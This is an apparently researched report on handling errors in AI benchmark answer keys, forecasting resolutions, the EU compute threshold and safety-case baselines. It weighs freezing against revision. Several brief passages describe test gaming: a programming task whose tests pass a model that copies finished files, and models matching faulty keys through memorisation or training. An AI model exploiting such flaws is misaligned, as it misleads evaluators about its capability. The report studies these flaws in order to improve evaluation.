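# Whether to Freeze or Revise a Reference Value When Errors Appear in AI Measurement and Regulation

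## What a reference value is and what can be done when it is wrong

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a leading test of how well AI systems do mathematics. The changes raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

A reference value is a number, answer key, date or baseline against which people score, compare or classify other things. Anyone who measures or regulates AI depends on several. When one turns out to be wrong, whoever maintains it can freeze or revise it. Freezing it means continuing to use it unchanged, which keeps next year's results comparable with last year's but carries the mistake into every new result. Revising it removes the mistake, but the new results may no longer be comparable with the old ones.

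JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines a reference value as a basis for comparison with other values of the same kind. It may be a true value, which nobody knows exactly, or a conventional value, which people know because they agreed on it. The answer key to a mathematics test is an attempt to write down true values and may contain errors. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a conventional value, so it cannot be false, although it may stop serving its purpose.

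### Four kinds of reference value in AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Its reference value is the answer key. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model receives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. If the key has the wrong answer to a problem, every model that solves it correctly therefore loses a point.

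Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect people's probabilities for future events and score them once the outcome is known. The reference value is the outcome the platform records. For a question about whether any AI system will score above 90% on some benchmark by the end of the year, an administrator enters Yes or No, and the platform calculates every forecaster's score from that entry.

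Some laws classify AI models by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. When a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its provider. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that this threshold was still in the text of 27 July 2026.

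The last kind is the baseline of a safety judgement. Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Both rely on comparisons. For example, a developer might argue that a model adds little to the danger of biological weapons because novices who use it do barely better at laboratory tasks than novices who have only a web search. The web-search group's result is the baseline. If that group happens to be unusually skilled, the model's contribution looks smaller than it is.

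### Error, obsolescence and redefinition

People call a reference value "wrong" in three different situations. The first is an error, where the value does not meet its own definition, as when the answer in an answer key was never the correct answer to the question. Metaculus has a usable test for this, which allows it to change a recorded outcome when the original decision was in error "given the information available at the time".

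Obsolescence means the value was right and the world then changed. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point to SelfAware, a 2023 question set whose key still has China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point. They selected the time-sensitive questions from five popular factual benchmarks and compared the keys with what they could find online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of those questions had an out-of-date answer.

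The percentages count every mismatch between the key and the answer that the search software retrieved. They therefore include entries that were wrong from the start and mistakes by the software, as well as entries that became outdated. People who checked a sample of the software's answers found about 90% of them correct. The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Random guessing would disagree with the key only half the time, which suggests that the passage of time doesn't explain all the mismatches.

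Redefining a reference value changes its purpose. Suppose the developer with the biology baseline stops comparing its model with a web search and starts comparing it with rival AI models already on the market. Neither baseline contains a mistake, but the comparison now measures what the model adds to the world as it is, rather than to a world without AI assistants. The measured danger will probably fall even though the model is the same. If the developer does this at every release, each time comparing the new model with the last accepted one, the result is baseline drift, in which the standard loosens a little each time without anyone deciding to loosen it.

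Which old results are suspect depends on whether the reference value was an error, became obsolete or was redefined. An error casts doubt on every result graded against the value, while obsolescence affects only results from after the facts changed. A model that named China as the most populous country in 2019 was correct, and regrading it against "India" would introduce a mistake. After a redefinition, the old results are still valid under the old definition, and whoever maintains the reference value mainly needs to give the new measure a new name.

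Errors can be hard to tell from obsolescence because many reference values carry no date. SelfAware drew on older question collections, so an answer in it could have been out of date when it was published in 2023. That answer is an error if the key was supposed to be correct in 2023, but obsolete if the key only had to be correct when the question was first written.

### A hard case: the threshold that covers more models every year

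The EU's compute threshold can also go out of date. Legislators wanted it to cover the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that training compute was one workable approximation of capability when the Act took effect, and that the "initial threshold" of 10^25 FLOP should change as technology did. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were at or above the threshold, and another 22 that might be. Several were barely over it, while the largest, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated forty-plus times as much compute as the smallest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, each model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the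 model does not belong in the class.

It is hard to call the threshold an error, because the number is conventional and nobody miscounted anything. A critic who calls it wrong would have to show that training compute was already a poor guide to capability when the Act took effect.

Whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold is obsolete depends on an undated phrase in the recital, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what has been recorded in "the most advanced" models. If that means the most advanced at any given moment, a model just over 10^25 FLOP has long since dropped out of the class, and the threshold is obsolete and ought to rise. If it means the most advanced when the Act took effect, a new model at 10^25 FLOP is probably at least as capable as those were, because training methods have improved. The threshold would then still cover the kind of models legislators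 wrote it for, though there are now more of them, and raising it would redefine the class.

The recital's two examples of reasons to adjust the threshold support opposite changes. More efficient hardware brings more models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms produce more capability from each FLOP, so anyone worried about a fixed level of danger has a reason to lower it.

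Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". This wording favours the moving comparison, so obsolescence is, on balance, the better label. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would still be wise to state which reading it had adopted, because people who care about absolute danger would see a looser rule where others saw an overdue update.

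### Six responses to a wrong answer key

An invented example shows what the keeper can do. A university group maintains a benchmark of 200 chemistry questions and discovers that the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Last year it tested Model A, which correctly answered 140 of the 180 questions with correct keys. Model A also correctly answered 12 of the other 20, but the key marked those answers as mistakes, so its published score is 70%. The group is about to publish a result for Model B, which correctly answered 150 of the 180 and 18 of the 20. Neither model gave an answer that matched a wrong entry in the key. A drug company has a rule that it buys only models that score 80% or more.

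| Response | Model A | Model B | Gain a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in silence | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Freeze with a published note | 70% | 75% | 5 points, with a warning |
| Forward revision | 70% (old key) | 84% (new key) | 14 points |
| Retroactive revision | 76% | 84% | 8 points |
| Parallel series | 70% and 76% | 75% and 84% | 5 and 8 points |
| Annulment of the 20 questions | 77.8% | 83.3% | 5.6 points |

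If the group freezes the key without telling anyone, it avoids work and embarrassment, and people with long-running charts can carry on as before. But Model B's developer loses a sale it had earned, and the drug company turns away a model that meets its standard. People outside the group can't allow for the problem because they don't know about it. A developer that trains its model on the key even gains points when the model learns the key's false chemistry. Meanwhile, more papers and purchasing rules come to depend on the faulty scores, so the error becomes entrenched and harder to correct each year.

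Scores graded with a frozen answer key are also less comparable than they look. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in a newsletter essay that one model's average score on a 198-question science benchmark ranged from 74% to 80% when they changed only the prompts and sampling settings. The test was so small that they could not tell these differences from chance. The 5-point gap between Model A and Model B might also be noise.

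The group can leave the scores unchanged and state in a published note that a tenth of the key is wrong, so even a perfect chemist would score 90%. This helps careful readers but not people who look only at the leaderboard, so Model B still misses the sale. If the group lists the faulty questions, outsiders can regrade the results, but for a benchmark with secret questions that would give away part of the test. Epoch AI used a note as a stopgap on 11 May 2026, when it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. That seems reasonable for a month, but a permanent note would leave every reader to correct the scores in the keeper's place.

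Forward revision means correcting the key for future tests only. Model B scores 84% and its sale goes ahead. Model A keeps its 70%, although it would score 76% on the corrected key. This harms Model A's developer, and anyone who compares the two models sees a gain of 14 points when the real gain is 8. The group can easily limit the damage by printing the key's vintage, meaning its state on the date of scoring, beside each score.

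With retroactive revision, the group also regrades Model A, to 76%. This gives both developers and the drug company a fair comparison. The group pays for the regrading and needs either Model A's stored answers or continued access to the model. If the developer has withdrawn the model and nobody kept the answers, Model A will have no revised score. Readers will also be unable to find the 70% that researchers quoted in good faith, unless the group keeps the old vintage available. A model that had matched some of the wrong entries would score lower after the revision, perhaps after its developer had won a contract on the old score.

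A parallel series keeps both keys in use and publishes two scores for every model. This serves both the historian of progress and the buyer, and it gives the group material for bridging, which is measuring the same things under both references in order to convert between them. The conversion will be rough because the new key adds 6 points to Model A and 9 to Model B, so no single adjustment fits both. A parallel series also doubles the group's upkeep, lets developers advertise whichever score is more favorable, and leaves the drug company to work out which score its 80% rule refers to. Keeping the old version available, as Epoch AI does with the first version of FrontierMath, takes less work, but it becomes a parallel series only if someone keeps testing new models with it.

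Annulment voids the 20 questions instead of correcting them. It is quick, and it works even when experts cannot agree on the right answers. But Model B loses credit for 18 correct answers, and the test becomes easier if the faulty questions were the hard ones.

Forecasting platforms can void whole questions. Metaculus records a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not cover them. In either case nobody receives a score, so a forecaster who saw the event coming gets nothing and one who was badly wrong is not penalized. Metaculus defends this as fair, likening a question's criteria to a legal contract. If two careful people reasonably read the same wording differently, it argues, scoring the question would punish one of them for no fault of their own. Manifold, another forecasting site, voids questions with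 unclear criteria only as a last resort. Moderators first try to get the question's creator to settle it, then may settle it themselves if three of them agree unanimously, and void it only if that fails.

A keeper can combine these responses. Epoch AI, for example, published a note, then corrected 135 problems and removed 12. But some of the six responses are hard to apply outside benchmarks. A legislature can hardly apply two compute thresholds to the same duty at once, since a developer either owes the duty or does not. A silent freeze also harms different people when the reference value is a safety baseline. In the chemistry example, it harms a developer and a buyer, who have reason to check the score. If a developer keeps quiet about a faulty baseline for biological risk, the people exposed to the danger may never learn that there was a comparison to check.

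## Finding the errors and working out what they do to the results

The university group with the chemistry benchmark knew which 20 of its answers were wrong, but people who maintain real benchmarks have to find the errors, and they can rarely reread every question. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for AI models, has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller reported labelling errors across ten widely used test sets, and MMLU-Redux (2024) did the same for MMLU. Both papers found that the errors could change how models rank.

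Most audits first use a quick method to choose which questions experts should read. That choice affects both the reported error rate and whether the correction raises or lowers scores.

### Rereading everything

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines. Outside specialists separately judged each question, its final answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts accepted a question unchanged only if they found nothing wrong with the question or the answer, and 641 passed. Where a flaw looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or merged them, producing 1,170 revised questions. The team could not settle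 the other 689 and published them with a note of the expertise each one needs.

Almost half the exam's questions had a flaw, but the team changed the question or the answer in only 624 cases. In the other 546, the flaw was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores because graders look only at the final answer. About 25% of the exam therefore had a known fault that affects scores. That share would rise to 53% if all the unsettled questions had such faults too.

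### Using models' answers as a clue

Checking a test takes less work if several models take it first and people read only the questions with odd results. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this with fifteen older benchmarks that models had nearly mastered. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key. They then corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect model should score 100%.

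The team removed 26 of 300 sampled questions, or nearly 9%, from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper's introduction gives 5%, but the team's annotations for 997 questions mark 88 as invalid, which supports the higher figure. The team removed only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. On most of the cleaned ("platinum") sets, no model answered every question correctly, which showed that some failures people had dismissed as noise were real.

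Reading every question that any model misses is practical only when models miss few. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead look for questions that strong models tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass. They start from the practice of summarizing a model by its average score, which makes sense only if a single underlying ability, θ, explains its performance. In the simplest version, question j has a difficulty z_j, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − z_j), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so across many models, success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another. If a question's correlations with the rest are negative, a wrong answer key is one likely reason.

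Truong and colleagues used the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. The method needs a varied set of models, because similar models make similar mistakes, so they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It can also flag sound questions when a benchmark tests two unrelated skills.

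Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, extend the same idea to 114 models. For each question, they fit one curve on which the most capable models almost always match the answer key and another on which they almost never do, and they flag the question if the second fits better. The model GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key, a figure less reliable than one from human experts would be.

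### Giving AI the first reading

AI can also inspect the test materials directly. This is most useful for programming benchmarks, where the answer key is a set of automatic tests and an auditor may have to run code to see whether they are fair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment.

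An AI reached those verdicts, and the team could check only some of them. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests models on command-line tasks, the agent found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently. Only 58% of its findings matched one of those fixes, but its true precision is probably higher because the maintainers hadn't caught every problem. Such audits are at least inexpensive. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15.

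For now it seems wise to let AI flag possible errors and have people decide which are real. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of this kind on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public programming tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI systems then ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

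### What a published error rate counts

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which items were checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of audited tasks were flawed. The audit covered only the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may contain more.

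For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck six physics benchmarks. For four of them, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists read only questions that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers.

| Benchmark | What the auditors read | Faulty |
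|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Vendrow and colleagues) | Questions that some model missed, in a sample of 300 | 26 of 300 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Zhai and colleagues) | All 2,500 questions | 624, and 689 unsettled |
| Its physics part (Ansari and colleagues) | 98 questions that one model always failed | 86 of 98 |
| CMT-Benchmark (Ansari and colleagues) | All 50 questions | 30 of 50 |
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 tasks that one model often failed | 59.4% of 138 |
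| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | 286 tasks that a filter flagged, of 731 | 200 or 249 |

Auditors also differ over what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded by one public leaderboard and found about 30 invalid, but only about two of those had a faulty question or answer key. In the rest, the grading software had rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7", which a new answer key would not fix. News coverage can also misstate an audit's figures. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the same paper, says that one benchmark in twenty is invalid, whereas the paper's 5% refers to questions within GSM8K.

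### The arithmetic of a faulty key

Once a keeper has an error rate, a short formula gives its effect on a model's score:

observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × g

Here e is the share of faulty questions, a is the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and g is how often its answer matches the key on the faulty ones. In the chemistry example, e was 10%, and Model A had an a of 77.8% and a g of zero, which gives its published score of 70%.

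The formula limits how high a model can score by answering correctly. A model that answers every question correctly has an a of 100%, so its score is 1 − e + e × g. If the faulty keys are plainly false, it never matches them and scores 1 − e. To reach 100%, a model must also match every faulty key.

Ambiguous questions lower scores less, because a model may guess the intended reading. In GSM8K, for example, 8.8% of questions were invalid, so a model that never matched the key on those questions could score at most 91.2%. Leading models scored about 95%, so they must have matched the key on at least two-fifths of the invalid questions.

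Faulty questions usually lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. Suppose a model would do as well on the faulty questions, once repaired, as it does on the sound ones. If its accuracy on the sound questions is a, the share of questions that are faulty is e, and it is marked right on a share g of those, then the faults lower its score by e × (a − g). With e at 20% and g at 5%, a model with 90% accuracy on the sound questions loses 17 points and one with 30% accuracy loses 5, so the measured gap between them is 48 points instead of 60.

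The effect is stronger when a question has only two possible answers. If the key is wrong, any model that answers incorrectly is marked correct. On such questions, a model that guesses at random still scores 50%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores only 10%.

In Zhai and colleagues' results, seven leading models had matched the old key on 8% to 20% of the questions that were later changed, and they scored 43% to 52% on the repaired versions. The changed questions made up a quarter of the exam, so a gain of 30 to 40 points on them should add roughly 8 to 10 points overall. The observed gains were about 8 to 11.5 points. But the strongest models did not gain the most. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the original ranking, had matched 19% of the old keys and gained 7.8 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2, second from last, had matched 8% and gained 11.5.

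So g varied between models. Perhaps stronger models are better at guessing what a badly worded question was meant to ask, or had seen more of the exam in training. A keeper should measure g for each model rather than assume it. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) does this for speech recognition by counting how often each model reproduces mistakes in the reference transcript that contradict the recording.

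Differences in g can also reverse rankings. The observed gap between two models is (1 − e) times their gap on sound questions, plus e times their gap in g. If g is equal, the better model stays ahead. The worse model overtakes it only if its advantage in g exceeds (1 − e)/e times its deficit on sound questions. With 5% of questions faulty and a deficit of one point, it needs an advantage in g of more than 19 points.

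Land and Bikel found a gap of that size. They tested reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training, and one agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. If 5% of questions were faulty, that gap would hide a real deficit of about two points. The seven models on Humanity's Last Exam kept their order after the correction because most of the gaps between their scores were wide. On GSM8K, where leading models score close together near the top, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after revision.

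### Why corrections tend to raise scores

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, every model's score rose, and the same happened in the audits of Humanity's Last Exam and the physics benchmarks. Part of the reason is that faulty answer keys lower capable models' scores. Another part is that auditors look hardest where models fail. If a wrong key matches a model's wrong answer, or a lax test passes a broken program, the model gets the point and nobody investigates. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge this and call their error counts a lower bound, because they could not catch a bad question if every model's answer matched the key.

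The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shows how large the effect can be. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on 202 questions before the audit and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the physicists excluded 86. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise 47.3% to about 82% without regrading any answers. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had solved many of the excluded questions correctly and the answer key was wrong. Even so, the audit's rule for choosing questions prevented it from finding any fault that had helped this model.

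CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is better evidence because the physicists checked all 50 questions. They found 30 faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol had originally scored 61%, and even a perfect record on the 20 sound questions would have earned it only 40%, so it must have received credit on at least 35% of its attempts at the faulty ones. An audit of only its failures would have missed many of these. Some of the credit was deserved, as when a question left out a convention and the model guessed it. The model's score still rose to 87.2% after the repairs, so the upward correction was not just a result of which questions the auditors chose to check.

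Lax tests in programming benchmarks are a more direct example of faults that flatter a model. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers named tests that let incomplete work pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found 4.1%. jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, went looking for such tests in Terminal-Bench 2 by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions. It gave 15 tasks a low rating, of which two proved to be false alarms and three were beyond the author's expertise to check. One task asks a model to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but its tests would also pass a model that copied the finished files from a folder left in plain sight. (The author had a fellowship at Fulcrum, a company that makes an auditing tool.)

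A random sample avoids the bias because selection doesn't depend on how models did, so faults that help a model are as likely to be drawn as faults that hurt it. Suppose a keeper draws 200 of 2,500 questions at random, and experts work out the answers without seeing the key or any model's response. If 30 turn out to be faulty, the error rate is about 15%, give or take 5 points. The keeper can also calculate g for each model from the 30, although with so few questions the estimate will be rough.

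The sample won't locate the remaining faults, so it works best alongside flagging, with experts reading every flagged question and a random selection of the rest. Land and Bikel flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and 81% of the flagged questions (about 700) were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Only 3% of the 18,000 unflagged questions had these faults, but that is still about 550 questions. A reviewer who read only the flagged questions would have missed more than two-fifths of the faulty ones.

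### When developers train on the key

Developers also train models on benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, software rewards a model whenever its answer matches the answer key, so if the key is wrong, the software rewards wrong answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such errors on training with MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as stroke risk.

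The benchmark's makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to do the calculations. GPT-4 sometimes misread the notes, and some notes lacked the information needed to calculate the score. Some scripts were also faulty, including one that counted a value twice when calculating a patient's level of consciousness.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times from the notes alone, and generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed. This gave them answers to 887 of the 1,047 test questions. The new answer differed from the key by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance in 220 cases, and Gemini classed another 66 scores as impossible to calculate from the note. At least 27% of the test key was therefore probably wrong. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answer in 37 and the old one in 10.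 Leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower under the old key than under the new one.

For the training experiment, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the old key and the other for matching the recalculated key, and kept everything else the same. Before training, each copy got 28% of the physicians' 50 cases right. Afterwards, the copy trained on the old key averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated key averaged 51.9%.

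The 50 cases exaggerate the harm because the team picked them for disagreement between the keys. Across all 887 test questions the difference was 8.7 points, and even that may be too high, because the answers were graded against the recalculated key. On three other medical tests the difference was about one point. The model still learned something from the faulty key, but much less than from the recalculated one.

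Training on a faulty key can also hide the fault, because it raises g. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a feature that wasn't in the instructions, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the feature from the software's release notes. As models learn a faulty key's answers, their own answers differ from it less often, and audits that rely on those differences become less likely to find the error.

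## Weighing lost comparability against a lasting error

Whether to freeze or revise a faulty answer key depends on what people use the scores for, because the same errors can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another.

The drug company that buys only models scoring 80% or more relies on the level of each score. Someone studying how fast AI improves needs the difference between this year's score and last year's. A customer choosing between two models needs only their ranking. A score can also be part of a promise, such as a contract that pays a developer only if its model reaches 60% on a named benchmark.

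### Which errors cancel

Some errors shift every score by the same amount. Suppose ten of the 200 questions in the university's chemistry benchmark are so easy that every model answers them correctly, but the answer key has them wrong. Every model then loses 5 percentage points. The differences between scores and the rankings are still right, but the scores themselves are too low. A model that deserves 82% gets 77%, and the drug company turns it away.

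More often, a faulty answer key lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Because this error grows with ability, it distorts the gaps between models as well as their individual scores.

Now suppose that 60 of the 200 keys, or 30%, are wrong, and that no model matches a wrong one. An old model can answer 20% of the questions correctly and a new one 90%, so the true gain is 70 points. Each model gets credit only on the 70% of questions with correct keys, so the old model scores 14% and the new one 63%.

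| What the group does | Old model | New model | Gain a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes the key | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
| Corrects only the new score | 14% | 90% | 76 points |
| Corrects both scores | 20% | 90% | 70 points |

Freezing hides 21 points of progress, which is 30% of the true gain. Forward revision, which corrects only the new score, exaggerates the gain by 6 points, which is 30% of the old model's accuracy. Forward revision comes closer here, but only because the new model is more than twice as accurate as the old one. For models of similar ability, it distorts the gain far more than freezing does. If the old model's true accuracy were 80%, the true gain would be 10 points, but the measured gain would be 7 points under freezing and 34 under forward revision.

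Forward revision can also reverse a ranking. An old model with a true accuracy of 80% keeps its published score of 56%, so a newer model with a true accuracy of 60% appears to beat it. The frozen key ranks the two correctly if neither model matches the key's wrong answers more often than the other.

FrontierMath is a real example of such a comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87%, but on the second version, for which Epoch AI had corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If GPT-5.4 Pro earned no points on those 128, it must have solved about 87% of the others to score 50%, and the whole 37-point gain could come from the revision. If the faults did not lower its score, the whole gain is real. The real gain is probably somewhere between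 zero and 37 points, and measuring it requires scores for both models on the same version.

### When chance matters more than the error

Scores also vary by chance, because a different sample of 200 chemistry questions would give slightly different results. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. That is about 2.5 points for the old model's 14% and 3.4 points for the new model's 63%. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is √(2.5² + 3.4²), or 4.2 points. Analysts usually allow twice that, so they would report a gain of 49 points, give or take 8, which is far below the true gain of 70.

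If the group corrected only the new score, analysts would report a gain of 76 points, give or take 6 or 7. That range just includes the true gain, so nobody could tell the exaggeration from chance. A larger test would reduce the sampling error but not the error in the key. With 20,000 questions, using the frozen key would still understate progress by 21 points, while the margin of error would be less than one point.

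When the answer key's error is much smaller than the sampling error, correcting the key reduces the total error only slightly. Statisticians combine the two as √(b² + s²), where b is the bias from the key and s is the standard error. On the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Gemini 3 Pro's score is 19% with a standard error of 6 points. The score is based on 48 problems, so one faulty problem can bias it by about 2 points. Correcting that problem would reduce the typical total error from about 6.3 points to 6.

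Epoch AI reasoned similarly in November 2025, when it began to accept test runs in which up to 2% of the attempts had failed to complete, explaining that this was usually well within standard errors. A rule like this sets a materiality threshold, which is the size, fixed in advance, that an error must reach to trigger a revision. The threshold should be lower if people average scores over many tests that share the same bias, because averaging reduces chance error but not the bias. It should also be lower if models cluster near an important cutoff. A two-point error hardly matters on a chart of progress, but it can decide a sale when a model scores 79% and the buyer requires 80%.

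### When the old model is no longer available

Correcting an old score sometimes requires running the model again. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The first fault was in the grading software, so Epoch AI regraded the answers that models had already given. The second problem was misworded, so the stored answers were to a different question and couldn't be used. Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Skipping the weaker models saved money, but each of their scores could be up to about 2 points too low.

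If the developer has withdrawn the model and nobody kept its answers, the group can still estimate the missing score by bridging. Suppose three other models are still available and the group grades each with both keys. They score 28%, 42% and 56% under the old key and 40%, 60% and 80% under the new one. Dividing each old score by 0.7 gives the new one. Dividing the withdrawn model's 14% by 0.7 gives 20%, which is correct.

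The conversion has to multiply as well as add, because the error is larger for more capable models. Simply adding 18 points, the three models' average rise, to the withdrawn model's score would give 32%, which is wrong.

The estimate is less certain than a regraded score. Dividing by 0.7 raises the old score's standard error from 2.5 to 3.5 points, so the group should report 20%, give or take 7 points (two standard errors). The group also has to assume that the withdrawn model matched the wrong keys as rarely as the others did. If it had matched 10% of them, its true accuracy would be about 16%. The old score of 14% is also lower than the scores of all three shared models, so the group is extending the pattern beyond the range where it has evidence.

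Bridging would therefore be a poor way to rank the withdrawn model against a close rival, but it is good enough to show that the gain was nearer 70 points than 49. The shared models should include weak ones. When Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, it reran a selection of recent, strong models. Those reruns help in comparing the leading models, but they provide little evidence for converting the scores of much weaker ones.

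### The case for freezing

The argument for freezing starts with the fact that people have made plans around the published number, and fairness requires that they know the standard before they act. In the example, a contract that requires 60% under the old key in effect requires an accuracy of about 86%, because only 70% of the questions can earn points. If the group corrects the key and the contract doesn't change, a model with an accuracy of 60% now qualifies, which is much worse than what the buyer agreed to.

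This is a good reason to give notice and keep the old key available. The contract can name which version of the key applies, and the group can correct the key for everyone else. The reliance argument is also weaker for people who sign contracts after the group has published the fault. Some people also rely on the number being right. The drug company, for example, chose an 80% rule because it wanted models that are good at chemistry.

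Freezing also protects against self-serving corrections. A developer benefits from reporting answer-key errors that lower its model's score and staying quiet about those that raise it. If the maintainer never revises the key, developers have no reason to lobby for changes, and nobody can accuse the maintainer of making corrections to favour a friend or funder.

Economists have a more general version of this argument. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a competent, well-meaning government that correctly judges the effects of its actions can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses are there, the government's best choice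 is to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government then has to build the dams.

In the simplest version of their model, people first choose an action x₁, partly based on the policy π₂ that they expect later. The government then takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ that looks best, ignoring how the expectation of π₂ affected x₁. The result is worse than under a binding commitment, unless expectations don't affect what people do or the change in what they do doesn't matter.

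The same thing could happen to a benchmark whose maintainer judges every complaint on its merits. Even if each correction were right, developers who expected this would look mainly for the errors that hurt them, and the errors left in the answer key would increasingly favour the developers who had complained most.

The remedy is to fix the procedure for revision, though the value itself can still change. Kydland and Prescott considered rules that respond to circumstances by a formula, and suggested that rules should be simple enough for everyone to see when an official breaks one. They also wanted rule changes to be slow except in emergencies, perhaps with a two-year delay. A benchmark keeper could announce that independent experts will audit a random sample of questions every January and that it will regrade every stored result. Developers would then have little to gain from selective complaints.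 A two-year wait would be too long for many benchmarks, but might suit a legal threshold.

The flood plain example also illustrates how a keeper who always freezes a number once enough people depend on it gives people less reason to be careful about depending on it. They can build on a number they know is wrong and expect the keeper to protect them.

A third argument for freezing, drawn from law, is that people can plan around a bad rule if they know what it is. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932) that following precedent is usually wise, because in most matters it is more important that a rule of law be settled than that it be "settled right".

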